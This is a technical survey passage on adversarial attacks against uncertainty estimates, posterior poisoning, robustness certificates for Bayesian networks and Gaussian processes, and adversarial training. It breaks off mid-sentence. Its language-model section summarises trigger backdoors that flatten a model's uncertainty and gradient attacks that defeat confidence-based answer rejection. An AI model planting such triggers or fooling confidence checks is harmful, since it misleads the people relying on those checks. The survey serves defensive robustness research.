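*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents ACE, an attack that changes a classifier's confidence but not its labels, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. ACE takes one FGSM step to lower the confidence score if the model classifies the image correctly, or to raise it if the model is wrong. If the step changes the label, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image.

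The measure of damage was the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage. An attack with full access to a 50-layer ImageNet network and a perturbation radius of 0.005 raised this average from 7.0% to 55.5%, while accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The worst possible confidence ranking, with every wrong answer above every right one, would give 58.2%. Under attack, almost all of EfficientNet's most confident 20% of answers were wrong.

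The next table shows ACE at the same radius when the attacker had no access to the model's parameters and computed the gradients on other networks. The attacker could still query the model for its labels.

| Model and confidence score | Networks that supplied the gradients | Average error, clean | Average error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 50-layer network, softmax | Same design | 7.0% | 43.7% |
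| Ensemble of five such networks | Same design | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| Ensemble of five such networks | Other designs | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| MobileNet, softmax | Other designs | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| MobileNet, 30 dropout passes | Other designs | 9.5% | 21.3% |

The ensemble resisted this attack considerably better than a single network, and larger ensembles did better than small ones. Dropout helped only a little, and 30 passes were no better than 10. When the attacker had full access, average error grew about eightfold for both the ensemble and the single network. At larger radii, the most effective attack on dropout's entropy targeted the ordinary softmax score with dropout off.

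An attacker using ACE needs the true label to know whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this and suggest that an accurate second model could supply the label. Attacks at their smallest radii also require the attacker to submit unrounded pixel values. Image files usually store colours in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the image would erase a change of 0.0005.

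### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

Dirichlet-based models produce an epistemic uncertainty estimate in a single pass. For each class $c$, the network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$, which acts like a count of similar inputs from that class. The predicted probability is $\alpha_c / \sum_k \alpha_k$. Outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a probability of 0.5, but the first indicates much less evidence. The network has one fixed set of weights, so it is a point predictor trained to output a distribution over class probabilities.

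*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) attacked four of these models, which had to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. In one test, PGD altered only the photographs to make them look unfamiliar, and in another it altered only the house numbers to make them look familiar. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, in per cent, and the lowest possible score appears to be 15.4.

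| Model | No attack | Photographs attacked, Euclidean radius 0.5 | House numbers attacked, Euclidean radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

Here, raising the uncertainty was not consistently easier than lowering it. This fits the averaging explanation, because these models have no separate posterior samples that must agree. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from only four models on one pair of datasets.

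Training on attacked images mostly made models more robust on familiar images and less robust on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. Kopetzki and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which certifies the decision that a model makes most often when random noise is added to its input. At the lowest noise level, the ordinary PriorNet certifiably recognised 83.2% of photographs as familiar and 3.7% of house numbers as unfamiliar. These figures changed to 99.8% and 0.0% after training on attacks against the label, and to 1.1% and 99.2% after training on attacks against the uncertainty. A model that gave every image the same answer would score 100% on one set and 0% on the other, so neither kind of training had made this model better at telling the two apart.

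### Poisoning the posterior

An attacker who can reach the training data can reshape every later prediction at once. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who inserts no false records and only deletes or copies true ones. If record $i$ appears $n_i$ times after the tampering, the posterior becomes

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}') \propto p(w) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^{n_i},$$

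with $n_i = 0$ for a deleted record and $n_i = 2$ for one that the attacker has copied once. The attacker chooses these numbers to bring the posterior close to a target distribution.

The example of a coin with unknown bias illustrates what the attacker can gain. The prior over the bias is uniform, and the true data are ten heads and ten tails.

| Tampering | Posterior mean for heads | Posterior standard deviation |
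|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Five tails deleted, five heads copied | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Every record copied once | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Copying every record doesn't change the most likely bias, so it wouldn't affect a point predictor fitted by maximum likelihood. But it narrows the Bayesian posterior, as if the data had contained twice as much information. With a Bayesian predictor, an attacker can therefore target the width of the posterior as well as the most likely bias.

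Carreau and colleagues need only posterior samples to plan the attack. In synthetic and real examples, they changed the conclusions substantially with little tampering, and could shape them almost freely if they accepted a greater risk of discovery. They could also corrupt one chosen conclusion while leaving the others nearly unchanged. Every remaining record is genuine, so checking records one by one would not expose the attack, though searching for duplicates might.

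### Confidence in language models

A language model normally runs with one fixed set of weights, so its confidence does not come from a posterior. But many systems use that confidence as a Bayesian system would use epistemic uncertainty, accepting confident answers and passing the rest to a person. The confidence may be stated, such as when the model writes that it is 80% sure, or computed from its word probabilities or internal activity. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in one open model. Stated confidence rose with the probability of the answer in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt, but its relationship with low entropy was weaker and often negative.

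The strongest attack on computed confidence resembles ACE. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images by up to 8/255 per pixel and required every character of the model's answer to stay the same. They saved each altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file before checking it. The tests covered four models, three sets of questions and seven confidence scores. For each score, they measured how often a random correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The median across the seven scores was 0.72 to 0.83 on clean images and at most 0.09 under attack.

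These figures assume an attacker who knows which answers are correct. An attacker without that knowledge can lower high scores and raise low ones, since confident answers are usually right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two scores, and the ranking still fell below chance on every model and set of questions.

They then simulated a system that rejects answers with low scores. In the worst case, it accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When the attack targeted the system's own score, using the system was less accurate than accepting every answer, in all twelve combinations of model and questions.

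A second, separately trained model that checked the answers helped only while the attacker had no access to it. The checker ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 66% of the time on clean images and 57% on images made to fool the first model. This fell to 48% when the attacker could query the checker's scores and to 29% when the attacker had its gradients. The attack is limited because it needs the answering model's gradients and a separate computation for each image. Compressing the images also reduced the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds.

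Attacks on stated confidence have been less precise. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors and searched for phrases that make a model sound less sure. They report that average confidence fell by up to 30%. Synonym attacks lowered it by 5.8 percentage points on average but also changed 22% of previously correct answers, so much of the effect may come from confusing the model about the question. Stated confidence can also help an attacker who wants a wrong answer. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses it as feedback, keeping word changes that lower it until the answer changes.

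An attacker who can fine-tune the model can plant a weakness in advance. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) trains a model to spread its probability almost evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The original answer remains slightly more probable than the others, so the model still selects it. The model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger.

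As with image classifiers, attacks that ignore uncertainty are easier to detect. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tampered with prompts on their way to a language model to make it answer factual questions wrongly. The successful attacks left the model more uncertain, so classifiers trained on its uncertainty levels could detect them. This result does not cover attackers who also target the uncertainty.

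Scores that compare several sampled answers are the closest equivalent to disagreement among posterior samples, although all the answers come from the same weights. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 uncertainty scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, and most withstood typing errors and earlier conversation. Instructing the model to answer confidently and without hesitation made many of the scores worse at identifying wrong answers, but those based on agreement between samples were less affected. The attack was mild because the same instruction preceded every question and nobody optimised it against the agreement scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left scores based on repeated sampling out of their main tests, so it is still unclear how well these scores would withstand a gradient attack.

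## Proving robustness of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given radius can change the output in a specified way. For a point predictor, the proof has to cover every input within that radius, but for a Bayesian predictor it also has to account for the spread of the posterior, which makes the available proofs much weaker.

### Two guarantees

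Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two guarantees. Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker may choose and $S$ the set of safe outputs. *Probabilistic robustness* is the posterior probability that a sampled network $f^w$ is safe on all of $T$:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\big(f^w(x) \in S \;\text{ for every } x \in T\big).$$

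*Decision robustness* holds if the decision based on the averaged prediction is safe for every $x$ in $T$.

A model with one weight shows how probabilistic robustness differs from robustness of the decision. The model predicts $wx$, and the posterior for $w$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The attacker may choose any $x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and an output is safe if it exceeds 0.5. For a positive weight, the lowest output is $0.8w$, which is safe if $w > 0.625$. That threshold is 1.875 standard deviations below the mean, so probabilistic robustness is about 0.97. The averaged prediction equals $x$ because the mean weight is 1, so it is never below 0.8 and the decision is robust.

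Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose a posterior consists of three equally probable networks in a two-class problem. Each network gives the true class a probability of 0.1 at one altered image, different for each network, and 0.9 everywhere else in $T$. No network is safe on all of $T$, so probabilistic robustness is zero. But the averaged probability never falls below $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.63$, so the decision is robust. Now suppose that 97% of the posterior gives the true class a probability of 0.51 throughout $T$ and the other 3% gives it 0. Probabilistic robustness is 0.97, but the averaged probability is about 0.495, so the predicted label is wrong.

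A Bayesian predictor outputs the label of its averaged prediction, so decision robustness is the guarantee that corresponds to robust accuracy. For this reason, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object in *BNN-DP* to probabilistic robustness, which they say does not directly concern attacks on the decision.

### Boxes in weight space

Checking whether a single ReLU network is safe on a region is already NP-complete, and a Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks. Wicker and colleagues therefore check whole sets of networks at once. To find a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, their algorithm repeats the first three steps below and then carries out the fourth:

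1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a set number of standard deviations.
3. Bound the output over every network in the box and every input in $T$ together, and keep the box if all the possible outputs are safe.
4. Add up the posterior probability, or mass, of the boxes kept, without counting overlaps twice.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to do the third step. If a weight and an input each lie in a known range, their smallest and largest products occur at the ends of the two ranges. In the one-weight model, a box from 0.8 to 1.2 gives products of 0.64, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.44 at the four corners. The lowest is above 0.5, so the box is safe, and it contains 68% of the posterior. A wider box from 0.63 to 1.37 is still safe and contains 94%. In a network, the algorithm adds up such ranges for each neuron, applies the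 activation function to both ends, and moves to the next layer.

The ranges always contain the true outputs, but are often much wider than necessary. If $x$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between $-0.4$ and 0.4, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as independent. Bounding each layer by linear functions of its inputs gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. With either method, failure to certify an input does not show that an attack exists.

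For decision robustness, the boxes $J_i$ do not need to be safe. The averaged probability of class $c$ is at least

$$\sum_i P(J_i) \min_{x \in T,\; w \in J_i} p(c \mid x, w),$$

where $P(J_i)$ is the posterior mass of a box and the boxes do not overlap. If they hold 90% of the posterior and give the true class at least 0.8 everywhere, the averaged probability is at least 0.72, which certifies the label. The remaining 10% counts as zero. Regression outputs have no such minimum, so this method gives no finite bound on the mean unless the boxes cover the entire posterior.

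The formula also discards some of the benefit of averaging, because each box may have its minimum at a different input. In the three-network example, treating each network as its own box gives a lower bound of 0.1, although the true minimum is 0.63. This certificate therefore cannot show any protection that a BNN gains from averaging networks that fail on different inputs.

An upper bound on the class probabilities can certify that a model stays *uncertain*. Suppose a system rejects any image for which no class probability reaches a given threshold. If the upper bounds for all classes are below that threshold throughout $T$, an attacker limited to $T$ cannot make the system accept the image. Wicker and colleagues applied this to an MNIST model given images of clothing. With a threshold of 0.4, they report certified uncertainty up to a radius of 0.06.

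### How much of the posterior a box holds

If the weights are independent, the mass of a box is the product of the masses for each weight. The table shows the largest possible mass of a single box for two network sizes. The larger network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 10 outputs, a common design for MNIST.

| Range of each weight | 1,000 weights | 101,770 weights |
|---|---|---|
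| ±3 standard deviations | 0.07 | $3 \times 10^{-120}$ |
| ±4 standard deviations | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| ±5 standard deviations | 0.999 | 0.94 |

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the case of 1,000 weights and three standard deviations to show that adding boxes does not solve the problem, because the number of fixed-width boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

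Widening the boxes restores the probability mass but loosens the bounds on the output. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 inputs of value 1, with weights that each have a standard deviation of 0.01. In a box of ±5 standard deviations, all the weights can move in the same direction, so the sum can change by $784 \times 0.05 \approx 39$ either way. Under the posterior, the weights vary independently and mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{784} \times 0.01 = 0.28$. The bounds must still cover the extreme case, and each further layer widens them again.

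These figures also cast doubt on some published certificates. Wicker and colleagues used five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations and report that an MNIST network of the larger size in the table, trained by variational inference, was certifiably correct on average up to a radius of 0.075. That range holds at most 98.8% of one weight's distribution, so the five boxes together hold less than $10^{-500}$ of the posterior. The lower bound on a class probability cannot exceed the mass of the boxes, yet the reported average is above 0.5. Either the boxes were much wider than stated or the code overcounted their mass.

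The same arithmetic affects their other variational results. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, they divided the inputs into 1.8 million regions and reported that 74% had a probabilistic robustness above 0.98. On traffic signs, they reported certifying 53.8% of 250 images at a radius of 2/255 for a convolutional network with 471,000 weights. That network was only 72% accurate because they had trained it to be easy to certify. Ordinary training reached 98% accuracy, but they could not certify any images for the resulting network.

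Batten and colleagues found an overcount in the code of a 2020 version of the method. The code merged the boxes' intervals separately for each weight, then multiplied the resulting probabilities. With two weights, for example, one box might contain the lower half of both distributions and another the upper half of both. Each box holds a quarter of the posterior, so the correct total is 0.5. But the merged intervals cover each weight's full range, so the code would return $1 \times 1 = 1$. With ten weights, the correct total would be 0.002, and the code would still return 1. The certificates published in 2020 were therefore too high, although the method was sound.

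Posteriors made of samples avoid the difficulty. HMC yields a finite set of networks, so each box shrinks to a single network, and its mass is that network's share of the posterior. The same is true of a deployed predictor that always averages the same 100 networks, so tools made for point networks can bound each network's output. In the collision-avoidance task, certification took 0.073 seconds per region for HMC and 0.544 seconds for variational inference.

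### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues improved the search for safe boxes in two ways. Their first method starts with a small box around each sampled weight vector and enlarges it step by step until the proof fails. The second also uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that raise the margin or leave it unchanged.

In the one-weight model, an uneven safe box can hold more of the posterior than a symmetric one. A safe box centered on the mean holds at most 94%, because it can't extend below about 0.63. High weights are all safe, so the box can extend further upward, and a box from 0.63 to 1.8 holds 97%.

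The next table compares the corrected version of the older method with the two new methods, using the same number of bound computations for each. The last three columns give the certified lower bound on probabilistic robustness, averaged over test images. The accuracy under PGD is for a radius of 0.05.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Certified radius | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
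|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 40% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 36% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 70% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The gain is large for networks with one layer. For an average image, at least 58.4% of the posterior is safe, which is different from 58.4% of the images having a certified label. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

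The CIFAR-10 row uses a radius of zero, which leaves the image unaltered, so it doesn't certify robustness to attacks. It shows only that, on average, at least 35.6% of the posterior classifies a clean image correctly. The network's accuracy was 72%, so the bound is very loose even without an attack.

Most of the MNIST networks were also almost point predictors, which is partly why the proofs work. Six came from the earlier work, and their weights had standard deviations of about 0.00001. For the neuron with 784 inputs of value 1, a box of ±5 standard deviations then changes the sum by only 0.04. Batten and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with standard deviations of about 0.001, including the one with two layers of 50 neurons.

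### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams and colleagues avoid boxes of weights. They bound the averaged prediction directly, using the fact that one can average over the last layer's weights first, then over those of the layer before, and so on back to the input. Write $h$ for the final output function, such as the softmax, $\phi$ for the activation function and $W_k$ for the random weights of layer $k$. The functions

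$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W_K z)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k(\phi(W_{k-1} z))\big]$$

end in $V_0(x)$, which is the averaged prediction for input $x$. This requires the weights of different layers to be independent, as they usually are in variational inference.

Only the simplest of these functions can be minimised exactly, so the method replaces each $V_k$ with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. These bounds remain valid as the method carries them back through the layers, because a function that is always below another also has a lower average.

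With Gaussian weights and a fixed input, the sum $a$ that enters a neuron is Gaussian, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average output of a ReLU neuron, which replaces negative sums with zero, has a closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, a)\big] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. For $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the average is 0.70. A bound that lets the sum vary by ±3 standard deviations gives only a range from 0 to 3.5. The formula is also convex in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so straight lines bound it closely as the input varies.

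The comparison was with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations and ignores whatever lies outside. For a network with two layers of 48 neurons, a cutoff of three standard deviations excludes 99.9% of the posterior. The table gives the average radius at which each method could prove that the label does not change.

| Data and network | Whole posterior (BNN-DP) | Posterior cut off at ±3 |
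|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| FashionMNIST, 1 convolutional layer and 1 of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00122 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00021 |

On MNIST, BNN-DP certified radii up to about twice as large as the older method's, even though BNN-DP covered the whole posterior. The older method reported larger radii on the convolutional networks, but these hold only for the part of the posterior that it kept. BNN-DP took 1.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 201 seconds for the older method.

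The bounds are still much looser for deeper networks. On a robot-arm regression task with an input radius of 0.01, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the mean was about 0.04 for networks with one hidden layer. With three layers of 256 neurons it was 69, even though the radius was only 0.0005. The older method's gap was in the millions.

### Bounding a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes allow more precise certificates because the posterior at any input has a known mean and variance. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020) compute the lowest and highest probabilities a class can reach anywhere in $T$. They first bound the latent mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $s^2(x)$ over $T$, then convert these into bounds on the class probability.

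With two classes and the standard normal cumulative distribution as the link from scores to probabilities, the averaged probability is

$$p(\text{class A} \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1 + s^2(x)}}\right).$$

Suppose the mean lies between 1.0 and 1.6 throughout $T$ and the variance between 0.2 and 0.5. Combining the lowest mean with the highest variance gives a probability of at least 0.79, which certifies the label. For other link functions, the method divides the range of latent scores into intervals and bounds the probability of each.

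The true minimum may be higher than 0.79, because the lowest mean and the highest variance may occur at different inputs. Branch and bound reduces the gap by splitting the region:

1. In one half, the mean may be at least 1.0 and the variance at most 0.3, which gives a lower bound of 0.81. In the other half, the limits may be 1.3 and 0.5, which give 0.86.
2. Evaluating the model at any single input gives an upper limit on the minimum. If one input has a probability of 0.82, the minimum lies between 0.81 and 0.82.
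3. The second half cannot contain the minimum, because its probabilities are all at least 0.86. The algorithm discards it and splits the first half again.

Blaas and colleagues prove that this method reaches any chosen precision in a finite number of steps, and the bounds are valid even if one stops early. The BNN methods have no comparable guarantee, because errors from bound propagation may remain however many samples they use. The number of steps can still be enormous for Gaussian processes, since splitting a region once along each of 784 pixels produces $2^{784}$ pieces, and the image tests covered only selected features of two or three classes.

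*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to regression, more kernels and sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise the training data with a smaller set of points.

As in the earlier squared-exponential kernel example, the variance changes the confidence but not the label, because the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the latent mean is positive. A point predictor with the same mean function therefore has the same certified radius.

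### From one confident answer to another

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) prove a lower bound on the number of input values an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction into a confident prediction of the other class. The bound holds for any starting input. The attacker may change each chosen value by any amount within its normal range, as when a sticker covers part of a road sign.

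They call a prediction confident if its latent score is as extreme as those of the top or bottom 5% of training points. A fixed probability threshold such as 0.95 would be easy to manipulate, because a heavily penalised model may never reach it and would then seem perfectly robust.

The algorithm bounds how much changing each input value can raise the latent mean, then adds up the largest bounds. If the three largest are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 and the two confidence thresholds are 3.0 apart, changing two values can raise the mean by at most 2.7, so the attacker needs to change at least three.

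In a test with three inputs, the thresholds were 3.97 apart. A more detailed version of the algorithm showed that changing two inputs could raise the score by at most 3.94, so an attacker would have to change all three to close that gap. The largest rise among a million trial changes was 3.49, which suggests that the bound was fairly tight.

Smith and colleagues also compared Gaussian processes with logistic regression, a point predictor, at telling 3 from 5 in images of 8 by 8 pixels, with 100 training examples. A successful attack was guaranteed to require changing at least three pixels for the Gaussian process, which was more than 80% accurate, but only two for logistic regression, which was about 70% accurate. Posterior uncertainty cannot explain this advantage, because the proof uses the latent mean but not the variance. A more likely reason is that the Gaussian process can fit curved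 boundaries.

### Does a better posterior give a better certificate?

Blaas and colleagues conclude that Gaussian process classifiers become more robust as the approximation to the posterior improves. They compared the Laplace approximation with expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by adjusting it to one data point at a time. Expectation propagation is usually more accurate, and it gave more robust classifiers on all three datasets they used. Patanè and colleagues found the same on four datasets.

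Both groups also found that robustness rose as they trained the hyperparameters, such as the kernel's lengthscale, for longer. This result supports the conclusion less strongly, because changing the lengthscale changes the model itself. A smoother kernel can make a classifier more robust without improving the approximation.

For BNNs, Wicker and colleagues obtained higher average lower bounds for HMC than for variational inference in the collision-avoidance task, and they take this as support for earlier claims that HMC is more robust. But the comparison relies on the variational bounds that the stated boxes cannot produce. The HMC bounds also lose no tightness from covering ranges of weights, so they could be higher even if the networks were equally robust.

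These comparisons are all between Bayesian approximations, with no matching point predictor. They are compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that HMC networks have almost no robust accuracy at the standard radii, because a better posterior may help at small radii but still give far too little protection at the standard ones.

### Guarantees that rely on sampling

Sampling takes less computation than proving a bound, but its result has a small, known probability of being wrong. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates probabilistic robustness by drawing networks from the posterior and checking each with tools for deterministic networks. By a standard inequality, about 740 draws are enough to estimate the share of networks that are safe to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of weights. If the check of each network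 is exact, the guarantee still covers every input in the region.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample inputs as well as networks. For each pair, they subtract the probability of the true class from the highest probability of a wrong class. This gives a score from $-1$ to 1, which is negative when the true class is the most probable. They then bound the average of the worst scores. On FashionMNIST with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the average was $-0.19$ over all scores and 0.89 over the worst quarter, each with a margin of 0.1, so a substantial minority of cases were confidently wrong.

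On MNIST, they report computing an interval 0.1 wide in 4.1 seconds, whereas BNN-DP took 25 seconds to produce one 1.57 wide. Only BNN-DP's interval is guaranteed to hold for every permitted input, including the one an attacker would search for. If adversarial inputs fill only a millionth of the region, random samples will probably miss them, and even including one would hardly change the average.

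Some recent work on "probabilistic verification" keeps the network fixed and makes the input random. *BaB-prob* (2025) tests whether a network answers correctly with probability at least 0.95 when Gaussian noise disturbs the input. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for such a probability by dividing the input space into safe and unsafe parts. These results suit sensor noise, but an attacker could choose any input that the network still gets wrong.

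*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) bounds a Bayesian model's expected loss on new data under attack, including when the attack radius differs from the one assumed in training. The bound applies to average performance, so it does not certify any individual prediction.

### The distance from point-network certificates

Certified radii for BNNs are far smaller than the radii researchers use to test attacks. On MNIST, BNN-DP's best average radius is 0.015, a twentieth of the standard 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.00011, almost 300 times smaller than the test radius of 8/255. It is also well below 1/255, the smallest colour change that an ordinary image file can store, so a certificate with this average radius covers no altered image that could be saved in that format.

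Certification results are much stronger for point networks. Tramèr's comparison of detectors and classifiers included a point classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, a radius more than 140 times BNN-DP's average. These two results are only roughly comparable, because one is an accuracy at a fixed radius and the other is an average radius. Wicker and colleagues describe their MNIST certificates as on par with results for deterministic networks, but those certificates are for the same variational network whose boxes contain almost none of the posterior.

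Part of the difference comes from training. Developers usually train certified point networks to keep the bounds tight, and *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to BNNs. Randomised smoothing also avoids tracing bounds through the layers. The rest of the difference comes from the posterior, since a certificate for a BNN has to allow for variation in the weights even when the input does not change.

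## Training probabilistic predictors to resist attack

Point predictors get most of their robustness from adversarial training, so a fair comparison requires Bayesian predictors that were also trained on attacked inputs. Since 2018, researchers have tried several ways to train them, which differ mainly in how they incorporate the attack into Bayes' rule.

### One attack on the posterior or one on each network

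Adversarial training of a point predictor attacks one network at a time, but variational training of a BNN works with an average log-probability over a distribution $q(w)$. The attack can go outside or inside that average:

$$\min_{x'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x', w)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\min_{x'} \log p(y \mid x', w)\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker has to find one altered image that harms the whole posterior, while on the right they may use a different image against each network.

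Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable networks and the attacker can make one of two alterations to an image. The first lowers network 1's probability for the true class to 0.2 and leaves network 2's at 0.9, while the second does the reverse. Either alteration gives an average loss of 0.86, and the averaged prediction still gives the true class a probability of 0.55, so the label doesn't change. If each network faces its own worst image, the average loss is 1.61. Training against a separate attack on each network therefore guards against a stronger attack than the real one, but it lets the trainer treat each sampled network as a point predictor.

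### Adv-BNN and its re-test

In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) choose each attack to maximize the loss averaged over the posterior, which is an independent Gaussian for each weight. During training, they draw new weights at every PGD step, then use the attacked image to update the Gaussians' means and standard deviations. They also multiply the penalty for departing from the prior by a factor of at most 1, because the full penalty can be too strong for large models. A factor below 1 typically makes the fitted distribution narrower than the variational posterior obtained with the full penalty.

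One study found that a Bayesian neural network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network. Images made to fool either network did about 85% as much damage to the other as images made for it directly. With adversarial training, the Bayesian network seemed much more robust than the point predictor. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 0.035, its robust accuracy was 45.4%, against 31.1% for the point predictor, with almost the same clean accuracy.

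Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, objected that the test attack used only one posterior sample per step. He repeated the test with the gradient averaged over many samples and also retuned the adversarial training of the point predictor. Problems in the published code limited him to STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images.

| Model, STL-10 | Clean | Radius 0.035, one sample per step | Radius 0.035, averaged gradient | Radius 0.07, one sample per step | Radius 0.07, averaged gradient |
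|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point predictor, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

When the attack averaged the gradients, Adv-BNN lost its lead over the point predictor. Training on this stronger attack restored a small lead, which Zimmermann thought might come only from the choice of training settings. His attack maximises the average loss, when it should maximise the loss of the averaged prediction. Correcting this could lower the Bayesian figures further.

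Adv-BNN's clean accuracy was still six points higher than the retuned point predictor's, with almost the same robust accuracy at the smaller radius. But retuning had lowered the point predictor's clean accuracy. Before retuning, Liu and colleagues had measured 63.2% on clean images and 27.4% under attack, so the three models may lie at different points on the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

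Liu and colleagues had checked their attack by running it for up to 1,000 steps, which made little difference. They expected the noise in the gradients to cancel over many steps, but it may not, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient and clips the result. If the gradient for one pixel is positive for 55% of posterior samples and each step is a quarter of the radius, the pixel moves up and down with a slight upward drift. Its average position settles about a third of the way from its original value to the upper limit, however long the attack runs. If the positive and negative gradients have similar sizes, averaging many of them before taking the sign gives a positive sign almost every time, and the pixel reaches the limit.

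### A sampler whose two steps contradict each other

In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ye and Zhu argue that training against one worst case leaves a model exposed to attackers stronger than the one assumed. They put a distribution on the attacked dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ as well as on the weights, and sample the two in turn:

$$p(w \mid \tilde{\mathcal{D}}) \propto p(w)\, e^{-L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; w)}, \qquad p(\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \mid w, \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{+L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}; w) - \gamma\, c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})}.$$

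Here $L$ is the loss, $c$ is the penalty for altering the data, and $\gamma$ sets how much that penalty matters. The learner prefers weights with a low loss, and the attacker prefers data with a high loss. Sampling alternately from two conditional distributions is called Gibbs sampling. It produces samples from a joint distribution if the two distributions are conditionals of it.

Arce and colleagues proved that these two do not. A case with two weight settings and two datasets shows the contradiction. Let the loss be 0 when setting 1 meets dataset 1 or setting 2 meets dataset 2, and 1 otherwise. Any joint distribution has an odds ratio

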